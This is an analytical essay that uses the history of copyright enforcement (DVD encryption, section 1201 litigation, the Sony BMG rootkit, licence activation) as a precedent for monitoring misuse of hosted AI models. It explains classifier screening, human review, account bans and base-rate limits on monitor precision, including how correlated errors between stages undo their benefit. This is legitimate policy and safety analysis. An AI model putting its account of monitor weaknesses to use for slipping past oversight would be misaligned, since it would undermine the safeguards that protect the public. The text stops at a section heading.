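# Copyright enforcement as a precedent for monitoring AI misuse

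## The tools of copyright enforcement and of AI misuse monitoring

Technical copyright enforcement uses software, hardware and supporting laws to prevent or detect unauthorised copying. It began with floppy disks and took its present shape in the 1990s, when music, films and books became files that anyone could duplicate. In AI misuse monitoring, companies that run large AI models on their own servers scan users' requests and the models' answers for signs that someone wants help with a weapon, a cyberattack or an act of violence. These companies have only a few years of experience with automated checks, compared with about thirty for copyright owners. In both fields, a private company automatically checks what people are trying to do with a computer and has to separate a few forbidden uses from many lawful ones.

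### Four tools against copying

The oldest of these tools is digital rights management (DRM), technology that confines a file, program or device to the uses its supplier permits. *The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement* (Erickson and Mulligan, 2004) describes the usual sequence. The supplier encrypts the file. When a user tries to play, print or copy it, a component inside the player software intercepts the action and looks for a permission that covers it. If it finds none on the user's machine, the software sends details of the request to a licence server. The server checks the user's identity, and perhaps a payment, then returns the permitted uses and the decryption key needed to open the file.

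The weakness of a digital lock is that its key ends up on a machine owned by the person the lock restrains. Someone who finds the key can decrypt the file, do without the player and tell others how to do the same. The second tool, anti-circumvention law, therefore forbids people to bypass a digital lock or supply tools for doing so, often even where the use itself would be lawful. *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a hostile account by a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, traces these laws to the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996, a United Nations agreement. The American version is section 1201 of the copyright statute.

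Fingerprint matching automatically detects copies of a work that are already in circulation. A claimant gives the platform a copy of the work, called a reference file. Software reduces this file to a compact signature, does the same to every new upload, and looks for a match. YouTube's Content ID is the best-known example. Fingerprint matching exists alongside notice and takedown, a procedure in which a host avoids liability by removing material after receiving a complaint.

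Licence telemetry is data that software sends to its maker to show whether a copy is licensed and how people use it. A lock that consults a server also produces some of this data, since each request shows the supplier who wants to do what with which file. Erickson and Mulligan argued that copyright and privacy had largely avoided conflict because, for most of copyright's history, nobody could observe private uses of a work. They warned that software that checks every use, even inside the home, puts the two "on a collision course".

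### How a hosted AI service watches for misuse

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers, so every request and every answer passes through the developer's systems. The developer can inspect them without controlling anything on the user's computer, which DRM always has to do. (An open-weight model, whose parameters people can download and run for themselves, is out of reach of this kind of monitoring.)

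OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the stages of misuse monitoring for ChatGPT, which begin with automated systems. These include lists of blocked terms, software that matches known files, and misuse classifiers, which are separate from the main AI model and judge whether a request or answer is dangerous. Most people who trigger one of these systems never reach a later stage, and OpenAI's help pages say that the usual result is a warning or a blocked answer. Another option is a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company does this with some biology questions to its Claude Fable 5 model.

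Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, along with the surrounding messages and the account's behaviour over time, because OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. OpenAI says that in its child-safety work, human experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it.

If the reviewers find a serious breach, the company closes the account, and the user can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but this does not measure the error rate of misuse detection, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, and most banned users never appealed.

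A small remainder goes to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many users or conversations were behind that total, or give a figure for any earlier quarter.

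Part of AI misuse monitoring works on the same principle as copyright matching. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (the American clearing house for such material) in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from comparing files with signatures of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for uncatalogued images. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) draws a similar distinction in computer security between signature detection, which finds known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones, and anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual and so can catch new attacks. Strictly speaking, a misuse classifier is neither, since its developers train it on examples of harm and hope that it generalises. Most dangerous requests have no reference file to match, so the classifier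 has to work from their meaning, which often depends on who is asking and why.

### Copyright as a first wave

Erickson, then an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, and Mulligan, who taught law at Berkeley, worried about a similar difficulty. They called DRM "just the first wave of a class of technologies" intended to enforce a broader set of organisational and public policies. Their evidence was limited to what existed in 2004, mainly corporate document security and the protection of private data, so the claim about public policy was a forecast, but their reasons for worrying about it remain sound.

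Software can reliably enforce only rules that reduce to yes or no. American copyright law allows "fair use" of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and courts decide what is fair by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A video player cannot determine these factors from a file. Monitoring AI misuse presents the same problem with dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, because a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question.

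Their other reason applies even when the rule is clear. A red light is unambiguous, yet a driver taking a sick passenger to hospital may be right to run it. A camera that issues a fine lets the driver act first and contest the ticket afterwards, but a device that physically stopped the car would not. Fair use developed in the same way, as people tried new things and courts ruled on them later. A lock that blocks every use the courts have not yet approved keeps the law as it was when the lock was designed.

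Erickson and Mulligan also considered a fix borrowed from the legal scholars Dan Burk and Julie Cohen, in which software would allow common fair uses automatically and an independent third party would issue keys for unusual ones. The drawback is that users must ask first and give up their anonymity. AI companies now offer something similar called trusted access, which places fewer restrictions on users who prove their identity or profession. It has much the same drawback.

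In a 2011 talk to a hacker congress, Doctorow argued from how computers work rather than from the law. He said regulators are used to removing features from products, and a car without a hands-free phone is still a car. But nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The nearest approximation, he argued, is an ordinary computer with hidden software that watches its owner and overrules them. Copyright owners were the first to ask for this, and Doctorow expected stronger lobbies to follow with more serious complaints that would make copyright look like "a minor skirmish". His examples were 3D-printed gun parts, software-controlled radios, self-driving cars and gene sequencing.

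The talk makes two separate predictions, that other interests would demand such controls and that the controls would fail and turn into surveillance. The prediction of failure depends heavily on the user owning the machine. It applies fully to a printer on a desk or an open-weight model on a laptop, but much less to a model on a company's servers, where the company can decline to answer. But surveillance is easier on those servers than it ever was with DRM.

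AI hardware is closer to Doctorow's case. Rohlf (2024) looked at proposals to build licences and usage reports into AI chips so that the United States could enforce its export controls, and found them "conceptually very similar" to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation. Location verification is a narrower measure with the same purpose. It checks that a chip is in the country it was lawfully sold to.

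Someone who favours strict controls on AI can accept this history and still deny that it settles much. An unlicensed copy of a film costs its owner a sale at most, while a biological weapon could kill a great many people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the main reason for the company's classifiers. If a control prevents even one attack with such a weapon, it may justify errors and intrusions that nobody should tolerate to protect record sales. Doctorow granted part of this, admitting that some programs would frighten even him.

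But higher stakes also require a more effective control. Rohlf observes that a broken phone lock does far less damage than a broken chip control, and that a state with a motive will spend far more on breaking the chip. A copyright lock may still be worthwhile if it stops most casual copiers, but a safeguard against catastrophe fails at much of its job if it stops most amateurs and misses the one capable group.

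### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

How often a monitoring system's flags are wrong depends on the quality of the detector and, more than most people expect, on how rare its target is. Suppose, using invented figures, that users hold a billion conversations with an AI model and that one in a million is dangerous. At that share, called the base rate, 1,000 conversations are dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of them makes 990 correct flags and leaves 10 false negatives, or failures to flag something the system was meant to catch. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, it produces 999,999 false positives, or flags on something lawful or harmless. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then 990 divided by 1,000,989, or about 0.1%, even though the detector is excellent.

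Catching the last ten would change almost nothing. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about computer break-ins in 2000, using the example of a small network with a million log entries a day, twenty of them from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless entries. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Axelsson also cited studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that people stop believing alarms well before they become that unreliable. Too many false positives therefore lead to false negatives, because operators stop checking the alarms.

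A second stage of review raises precision because dangerous conversations are more common among flagged conversations (about one in a thousand) than among all conversations (one in a million). If the second detector is exactly as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 980 of the 990 true flags and about 1,000 of the false ones, which raises precision to nearly 50%.

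Independence is a lot to ask. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, shows that the false-positive rates of two stages multiply when their errors are unrelated, and that the benefit shrinks to nothing as the second comes to repeat the first's mistakes. In the invented example, repeating just a tenth of them is enough to spoil most of the gain:

| | One detector | Second stage, independent errors | Second stage repeats a tenth of the first's false positives |
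|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 990 | 980 | 980 |
| False positives | 999,999 | about 1,000 | about 101,000 |
| False negatives | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.1% | about 50% | about 1% |

The second stage has drawbacks even when it works. It doubles the number of missed dangers, from 10 to 20. If human reviewers do the work and need two minutes per conversation, a million flags take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for about twenty people. The reviewers would also read a million conversations, nearly all of them harmless, that users may have thought were private.

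Companies reduce the cost of monitoring by automating the second stage. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that used little compute screened everything and sent about 10% of traffic to one that used more. The first classifier could be set to flag traffic readily because its flags led only to a closer look, never directly to a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar pairing for Google's models. Anthropic's final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. The lower rate is an improvement for users, but it doesn't measure precision. At the base rate in the invented example, 0.05% would still mean about 500 flags for every dangerous conversation.

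Relative improvements can hide the same gap. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in early tests, a new OpenAI classifier for images of child abuse flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, which made each flag about twice as likely to be right. This doesn't tell us the tool's actual precision, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 90%. In the first case, a human reviewer would still find that almost all the flagged images were false alarms.

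### Questions for every system

Whether a system is worth having depends on the harm its errors cause as well as on its precision. A thousand needless visits from the police would be far worse than a thousand needless fallbacks to a weaker model. DVD encryption, upload matching, gun-detecting printers and AI classifiers have little in common technically, but the same questions apply to each. Who wanted the system, and who paid for it? These are often different parties, and the one that pays has a reason to do the job cheaply. How often does the system err, in which direction, and has anyone outside the company been able to check? Do casual users get round it, or just the determined few it was meant to stop? Who bears the harm when it fails or misfires?

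## DVD encryption and the law against breaking digital locks

Film studios began to consider selling films on digital discs in the early 1990s, but they worried that people could make perfect copies. Each successive copy of a video cassette looks worse than the last, while a digital file loses no quality however often people copy it. The studios held back their films until they had some protection. They got an encryption system in 1996 and a law against breaking it in 1998. The law is still in force, although people broke the encryption within three years of the first discs' release.

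### A lock that came with a contract

The film studios began serious talks about protecting DVDs in late 1995 or early 1996, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). The electronics and computer industries joined the talks because they would have to build whatever the studios chose. They wanted something that added little to the cost of their products, a judge found in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009), a later case about the Content Scramble System (CSS). Two electronics makers, Matsushita and Toshiba, offered CSS, and the studios adopted it.

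CSS encrypts the sound and picture files on a disc. To unscramble them, a player needs the decryption method and several keys, some stored on the disc and others in the player. The studios did not make players, so they had to let manufacturers have the keys, but only those that signed a licence. A manufacturer paid no royalty, just an administrative fee of a million yen (about $9,200 in 2000) for each category of product. It had to keep the keys secret and build players that would show a film without helping anyone copy it. The DVD Copy Control Association, which took over the licensing, later had five directors from film companies, three from electronics makers, three from computer makers and one at large.

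The encryption mattered mostly because it gave manufacturers a reason to sign. American law does not generally require them to design products that respond to a copy-protection signal, and the statute that protects digital locks, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, is explicit about this. (Congress made an exception for VHS recorders, and regulators later tried to add another, the "broadcast flag", for digital television.) A manufacturer could therefore have ignored a plain "do not copy" marker on a disc, but it needed keys to make a player that could play an encrypted one.

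The studios' own experts had trouble explaining how CSS prevented copying. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who testified for the other side, said that it could not stop someone from copying the encrypted files to another place. One studio expert could say only that licensed players were not allowed to copy them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), concluded that what prevented copying might well be some other protection that manufacturers had added to meet their lic*ence* terms. CSS also did not check who was watching. *"Authority of the copyright owner" in 1201(a)*, a public comment to the Copyright Office, pointed out that a licensed player accepts any CSS disc, no matter who inserts it.

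The first DVDs went on sale in 1997. By the summer of 2000, the studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD, over five million American households owned a player, and DVDs brought in about 35% of Warner Brothers' home video revenue.

### How the lock broke

Every DVD player had to contain the secret keys for decrypting films, so one carelessly designed player was enough to expose them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online names reverse-engineered a licensed software player and found the keys. They wrote a program called DeCSS, which decrypted a film and saved it as an ordinary file, and Johansen put it on the web. Within months hundreds of sites offered it.

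The studios sent letters demanding that sites remove the program, with partial success. In January 2000 they sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, who had posted the program with an article about it. When a judge ordered Corley to take the program down, he complied but kept a list of links to other sites that carried it. By July the list had nearly 500 entries. Prosecutors in Norway charged Johansen, but two courts acquitted him in 2003.

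It is hard to say how much piracy DeCSS had caused by then. The studios' expert needed up to 45 minutes to unlock *Sleepless in Seattle*, then ten to twenty hours to compress it and match the sound to the picture, and about six hours to swap it online for *The Matrix*. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone using DeCSS to unlock a particular film and send it over the internet. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who tried the case, was not persuaded by this lack of evidence, because advertisements for unlocked films had multiplied after the program appeared and connections were getting faster. He compared DeCSS to a newspaper that prints the combination of a bank vault, forcing the bank to change the lock even if nobody uses the number. The studios could not easily change their lock, because a new system might have made millions of existing players useless.

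### What section 1201 forbids

The studios sued under section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress had added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 separately bans bypassing a digital lock and supplying the means to do so. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) distinguishes access controls, which stop people from opening a work without permission, from copy controls, which stop them from reproducing it.

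| | Bypassing the lock | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Copy control | Allowed, though the copying itself may infringe copyright | Forbidden |

Congress left people free to bypass copy controls, but this has little practical effect because many locks control both copying and access. The Copyright Office gives the DVD as an example. Someone who unlocks a disc to copy a lawful thirty-second clip also bypasses an access control, which the law generally prohibits.

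A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to bypass a lock, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for that purpose. The law bans making, importing, selling or giving away such tools. For wilful violations committed for profit, the law firm Holland & Knight (2002) listed maximum penalties of a $500,000 fine or five years in prison for a first offence, and double those amounts for a later one.

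### Why lawful use is no defence

Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000. Corley's lawyers had argued that the statute did not protect CSS, because it covers a measure that "effectively controls access" and CSS was a weak cipher with a 40-bit key. Kaplan answered that a lock is effective if it controls access in ordinary operation, when nobody is attacking it. Otherwise the law would protect only unbreakable locks, which don't need it. This reading follows from the wording of the statute, but it gives a company the same legal protection for a weak lock as for a strong one.

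The defence also said that Johansen had written DeCSS so that people could watch DVDs on computers running Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player at the time. Kaplan doubted this because the program ran on Windows, and he thought the motive was irrelevant anyway. The statute lets programmers bypass a lock to make their own software work with somebody else's. But it lets them share what they learn only for that purpose, and Corley had simply copied DeCSS from another site.

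The fair use argument failed for a more basic reason. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but the studios had accused Corley of supplying a tool, a separate wrong for which Congress had deliberately provided no fair use defence. Before 1998, a device's lawful uses could keep it legal. The Supreme Court had allowed video recorders in 1984 largely because so much home taping was lawful or unobjectionable. Under section 1201, a device can be illegal even if it has substantial lawful uses.

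The district court acknowledged that this could hinder fair use. Kaplan gave the example of a film professor who wants to put two scenes from different films on one disc for a lecture. That might well be fair use, but it would be difficult or impossible without breaking CSS. He wrote that Congress had chosen to leave people without technical skill in that position, and that only Congress could change it.

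Corley appealed on constitutional grounds and lost in November 2001. The appeals judges accepted that computer code can be speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. But DeCSS also opens a film at a click, whereas a recipe produces nothing until a cook understands and follows it. The judges held that the government could regulate what the program does, much as it could ban skeleton keys for jail cells even if some had slogans engraved on them. They also upheld the ban on links, though they admitted that any ruling would either restrict some communication or permit some unlawful decryption.

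The appeals court was less receptive to the claim that the law abolished fair use. It noted that the statute's clause preserving fair use protects what people do with a work once they have it, not the act of breaking the digital lock. Critics could still quote a screenplay or film the television screen with a camcorder, but the law did not entitle them to a perfect digital copy.

### Permission every three years

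Congress wrote some permanent exceptions, but most are narrow. A library may break the lock on a work to decide whether to buy it, but only if it cannot reasonably get the same work in another form, and it must not keep the copy longer than the decision takes. The exception does not allow anyone to supply the library with a tool for breaking the lock. An encryption researcher must have obtained the work lawfully and tried in good faith to get permission first, and a court must consider whether the researcher works or has trained in the field. A security tester needs the system owner's authorisation. Users may disable a lock's undisclosed collection of their personal data if this does not otherwise change access to the work.

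All other exemptions come from a rulemaking held every three years. People petition the Copyright Office, whose head takes evidence, consults an agency of the Commerce Department and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. The process takes a little over a year. Each exemption lasts three years and lets people bypass the lock on a particular kind of work for a particular purpose. The categories are narrow, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) has separate entries for film excerpts in documentaries, noncommercial videos, nonfiction e-books and several sorts of teaching.

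The Librarian can suspend the ban on bypassing digital locks but not the ban on tools for doing so, which leaves a large gap in this arrangement. A professor may be legally allowed to unlock a disc, but nobody may lawfully sell the professor a program to do it. Lawyers have disagreed about whether exempt users may write their own. An exemption is therefore most useful to people who have technical skill or are willing to use an illegal tool for a legal purpose.

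Existing exemptions have become somewhat easier to keep because they now go through a shorter renewal procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the tenth round in June 2026, and the exemptions it renews will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Nobody opposed renewing the exemption for using other companies' 3D-printing materials, and in October the Office announced that it intended to renew it, according to Weinberg (2026) in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*. Every existing exemption got the fast track except the one for repairing medical devices, to which the manufacturer Philips and the trade group AdvaMed had objected, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. New exemptions are harder to get than renewals. The previous round, in 2024, produced three new exemptions, none of them for AI research, according to MLex in *US Copyright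 Office concludes ninth triennial without granting exemption for AI research*.

Like the locks themselves, the process makes people ask first, and a company that objects can make them prove their need all over again.

### How the law spread

In 1995, a group led by Bruce Lehman, the Clinton administration's commissioner of patents and trademarks, proposed banning devices that defeat copyright protection. Film, music and software companies supported the proposal, but libraries, telephone companies and electronics makers fought parts of the resulting bill, and it stalled. Lehman took the idea to the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva, which adopted two treaties in December 1996, one for authors and one for performers and record producers.

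The treaties were milder than the American draft. They require "adequate legal protection" against breaking locks that restrict acts which authors have not authorised or the law does not permit. A country could have complied by punishing only people who broke a lock in order to infringe. Congress went further. It banned bypassing access controls even when no one infringed copyright, banned tools for breaking locks, and presented the result as the way to implement the treaties. Lehman said in 2007 that the administration's copyright policies had not worked out well, and partly blamed the record industry for adapting too slowly.

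The European Commission proposed the EU's version to carry out the treaties and harmonise national laws, and record and film companies lobbied hard for strong protection. Like the American law, the 2001 directive bans both bypassing digital locks and the tools for doing so. One useful difference is that governments must ensure people can make certain lawful uses of works, such as some copying by libraries or use by disabled people, if rights holders do not voluntarily allow them. This duty does not cover works sold online on agreed terms, which are a growing share of what people buy. In a 2014 case about Nintendo game consoles, the EU's highest court added that protection must be proportionate.

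Trade agreements then spread the American model to other countries. In 2002 Congress told its negotiators to seek intellectual property rules similar to those in American law, and the copyright industries' trade groups lobbied for such rules. Agreements with Singapore, Chile, Australia and South Korea all included anti-circumvention terms. Australia's law had targeted suppliers of circumvention tools and left users largely alone, and in 2005 its High Court ruled that Sony's lock on the PlayStation did not qualify for protection. Parliament rewrote the law the following year to comply with the trade agreement. These agreements also restrict the United States, since Congress cannot loosen section 1201 very far without violating them.

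### Printer cartridges, garage doors and a music industry contest

Erickson and Mulligan warned that the control a digital lock gives its owner "may have little or no relation" to the rights in copyright law. Almost every modern product contains copyrighted software, so a manufacturer who locks that software can try to use section 1201 against competitors who don't want to copy anything.

Lexmark, a printer company, sold discounted toner cartridges on the condition that buyers return the empties only to Lexmark. A chip in the cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not work with refilled cartridges. Static Control Components made a replacement chip, and Lexmark sued, claiming the chip bypassed the lock on its printer software. A district court stopped sales of the chip in 2003. The Sixth Circuit appeals court overturned the order twenty months later, reasoning that anyone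 who bought the printer could read its program directly from memory, so the code did not control access to it.

Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, used the same theory against Skylink, which sold a universal remote control. The Federal Circuit rejected it in 2004, holding that the statute applies only if the bypass is reasonably related to copyright infringement. Homeowners don't infringe any copyright by opening their own garage doors. This limit would have been sensible for the whole country, but another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to adopt it in a 2010 case about the game *World of Warcraft*, so whether it applies depends on where the parties sue.

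In both cases the competitor won, but only after paying for years of litigation. A threat to sue can be enough to deter someone who cannot afford that, as Felten discovered shortly after testifying in the DVD case. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and technology companies, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could remove its experimental watermarks (inaudible marks that would let devices recognise protected music). Felten and colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported defeating all four watermarks, and gave up any claim to the prize rather than sign a confidentiality agreement.

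When the researchers prepared to present the work at a conference in April 2001, a music industry lawyer warned them in a letter that publication could expose them to action under the 1998 Act. They withdrew the paper. In June they sued for a ruling that they could publish, and the industry said it had never meant to take them to court. They presented the paper that August, and in November a judge dismissed the case because no real dispute remained, so no court decided whether the work was legal. The exception for encryption research might not have covered it, because the statute defines encryption as scrambling, and a watermark doesn't scramble anything.

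*IP Rights and DRM* (Dang and Lim, 2006), a guide written for copyright owners, records critics' claim that episodes like this kept computer security experts from sharing research, and even from holding conferences in the United States. Nobody can count the papers that went unwritten. But the industry had asked outsiders to find the flaws in its system and then threatened those who did, and such threats make it harder to learn whether a safeguard works. Anyone who relies on outsiders to test AI safeguards therefore has an interest in protecting those testers.

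Reddit is putting the law to a new use by suing SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity over the automated collection of posts. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, Stoltz (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the suit would also obstruct researchers and journalists who study the public web.

### Whether locks pay

Rights holders make a serious case that the law has to target the tools for breaking locks, because by the time infringement is visible it is too late to act. A pirate who wanted to sell copies of a book once needed a printing press, and the publisher could trace the copies back to it. With a program like DeCSS, Kaplan observed, everyone who receives a film can pass on both the film and the means of unlocking more. The law's supporters in Congress added that without this protection owners would not release their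 works in digital form at all. Dang and Lim also argue that a lock lets a studio charge a low price to people who want to watch a film once and a higher price to those who want to keep it, so more people can afford to see it.

The argument about price is the strongest of these, and online film rental depends on the kind of pricing it describes. The claim that owners would otherwise have kept their works off the market is weaker. The studios began selling DVDs in early 1997, more than a year before Congress passed the Act, although they already had CSS and may have expected the law. The record labels later tested the claim by selling music downloads without digital locks.

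The four major labels removed DRM from their music downloads at different times between 2007 and 2009. Laurina Zhang's *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018) used the differences in timing as a natural experiment, comparing changes in sales of albums whose label had removed DRM with changes for albums whose label had not. The sample contained 5,864 albums by 634 artists. Removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10% on average. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30%, while the best-selling albums had no measurable gain. Zhang's explanation is that sharing music helps people discover albums they would not otherwise have found, whereas they already know about the hits.

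This is good evidence that the locks on music downloads lost rights holders money, at least on most of the catalogue, but weaker evidence about locks in general. Nearly all of these albums were already on sale as unprotected CDs, so pirates had no need to break the locks, which inconvenienced only paying customers. If a film exists only in locked form, someone has to break the lock to pirate it. Some of the unlocked downloads also had better sound, which may account for part of the increase.

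Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai showed in a mathematical model published in 2011 that removing DRM can reduce piracy, because unlocked downloads compete harder with CDs and prices fall, though profits may also fall. Tor, a science fiction publisher, dropped DRM from its e-books in 2012 and reported a year later that it had seen no discernible increase in piracy, but it had no comparison group. No comparable test exists for DVDs, because the major studios did not sell unlocked discs alongside locked ones. DVD sales kept growing for years after DeCSS appeared, which could mean that the lock had never mattered much or that it still stopped enough ordinary buyers from copying.

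### Why a broken lock was still worth having

Even though anyone could download DeCSS, the studios kept CSS on their discs because it still gave them power over companies. A manufacturer that wanted to sell players in shops needed keys, which still came with the licence. The studios could sue it under section 1201 if it built a player with stolen keys, and could also sue for breach of contract if it signed the licence and then broke the terms.

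In 2008 the software company RealNetworks released RealDVD, a program that saved a copy of a disc to a computer. RealNetworks had a licence for CSS, the DVD encryption system, and RealDVD's copies stayed encrypted and would play on only a few machines. This made the program much less useful to pirates than the free tools that had been online for nine years, but the studios still sued. In 2009 a judge halted sales, finding that the company had probably violated both the licence and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. RealNetworks later withdrew the product and paid $4.5 million towards the studios' legal costs. 321 Studios, which had sold popular DVD-copying software without a licence, had already closed in 2004 after losing in court.

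The studios could therefore control what kinds of DVD machine the public could buy, but not what a determined teenager did with a disc. This worked reasonably well for them because most of their income came from people who bought their equipment in shops. Chip and printer manufacturers are easy to regulate for the same reason DVD player makers were, but the people those controls are meant to stop are more like Johansen than RealNetworks.

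The ban on breaking DVD encryption also affected people who had never copied anything. At the time of the trial in 2000, two companies were planning licensed DVD players for Linux, but six years later *Internet Law 2006* (2006), a law course's web page, still listed the difficulty of obtaining one as a problem for Linux users. These users had bought their discs and computers, but the easiest way to play the discs on those computers was with a program that nobody in the United States could lawfully give them.

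## Software that reports on its users: Sony BMG, Windows and Denuvo

The copy protection on DVDs sent no information back to the film studios, so they could not tell who owned a player or what it played. Software companies could learn far more once their customers were online. In 2001, Microsoft began requiring home users to activate Windows, and other companies built programs that identify the computer they are on and must get authorization from a remote server to run.

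### How a licence check works

A licence check usually starts when someone installs a program. The program reads details of the computer's parts, such as the processor and the disk drive, and reduces them to a short code that identifies the machine. Engineers call this code a fingerprint, but it is unrelated to the fingerprint matching that platforms use on uploads. In a step called activation, the program sends the code to the maker's server with the product key from the purchase. The server checks that the key is genuine and not already in use on too many machines, then returns a token, a small file that lets the program run on that computer. If someone copies the program and the token to another computer, the fingerprint no longer matches.

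Some programs never contact the server again unless the owner replaces several parts of the computer. Others check in every day or every few weeks, which lets the maker cancel a key that has turned up on a pirate site. Customers usually get a grace period of several days in which the program works without a successful check. After that, the maker can show a warning, switch off some features or stop the program.

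Each check sends the maker the product key, the machine's fingerprint, the program's version and the internet address, which gives a rough location and sometimes the name of an employer. Many business programs also send a log of which features people used and for how long. Users do not always know about these reports. In June 2006 Microsoft acknowledged that part of Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA), its anti-piracy system, was contacting the company every day, and promised to reduce this to once every two weeks.

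The maker also has to decide what the program does when it can't reach the server. If it keeps running, a pirate only needs to keep it offline. If it stops, a server outage locks out paying customers. A compromise is a grace period, in which the program runs for a few days without the server. Customers can then keep using it through a short outage, and pirates gain only those few days.

Customers can lose access to their purchases when an authorisation server closes for good. In April 2008 Microsoft told customers of its defunct MSN Music store that it would soon stop authorising their songs on new computers. The songs would keep playing on computers that were already authorised, but customers would lose them when those computers wore out. After complaints, Microsoft agreed to keep the servers running until at least the end of 2011.

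### The music discs that hid their software

Sony BMG, then one of the four major record labels, wanted to stop people from copying CDs on their computers. It could not encrypt the music, as the studios had done with films, because ordinary CD players could not have played encrypted discs. Instead, it put software on the discs that installed itself on Windows computers and interfered with copying.

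Between January and November 2005, Sony BMG made more than 12.6 million discs with one of two copy-protection programs, according to the complaint summarised in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*. TV Technology's *Sony BMG compensates consumers for introducing security risks* reports that about 7 million of the discs were sold. The programs, MediaMax from SunnComm and Extended Copy Protection (XCP) from First 4 Internet, limited the number of copies a buyer could make. They also monitored what people listened to in order to send them marketing messages, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency.

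XCP was the more notorious because it contained a rootkit, software that hides files and running programs from the computer's owner. The rootkit was so indiscriminate that other people's malware could use it to hide too, and some did so within two weeks of its exposure.

Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found XCP on his own computer and published an analysis on 31 October 2005. Sony BMG first denied that there was a problem and then made halting efforts to release a removal program, according to Computerwoche's *Sony settles with FTC on rootkit fracas*. Edward Felten, the Princeton researcher whose paper on watermarks the music industry had tried to stop, and his student Alex Halderman found that an early version of the removal tool opened a worse security hole than the rootkit. They had known about flaws in the discs for several weeks before Russinovich published, but delayed warning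 users while they asked lawyers whether section 1201, the law that protects digital locks, made this legally risky.

In mid-November Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs. It had shipped about 4.7 million, of which customers had bought about 2.1 million. Buyers brought class actions, which the company settled in 2006 by offering replacement discs along with free downloads or a small payment. The company then faced claims from state attorneys general. It paid California $622,000 in penalties and $128,000 in costs, and InternetNews' *Sony BMG Settles FTC DRM Charges* mentions a further $4.25 million paid a month before its federal settlement.

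The FTC announced its own settlement in January 2007 and made it final that June. Sony BMG had to disclose any limits on the use of its CDs, get consent before installing software and provide a reasonable way to remove it. The company could not use the information it had already collected for marketing. It also had to exchange discs until the end of June and pay customers up to $150 each to repair damaged computers. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) states that the settlement was not an admission that Sony BMG had broken the law.

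The order also barred the company from installing software that hid itself. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times, *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007), argued that this term all but guaranteed that people would defeat any copy protection of this kind, because hackers can easily find and disable a visible program. By then Sony BMG had given up on protected CDs anyway. Software that restrains a computer's owner lasts longer if the owner can't find it, but security experts teach people to remove hidden software. Doctorow warned in 2011 that copy protection would end in computers that secretly watch their owners. Sony BMG had already sold CDs with software that did this.

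### When the server gives the wrong answer

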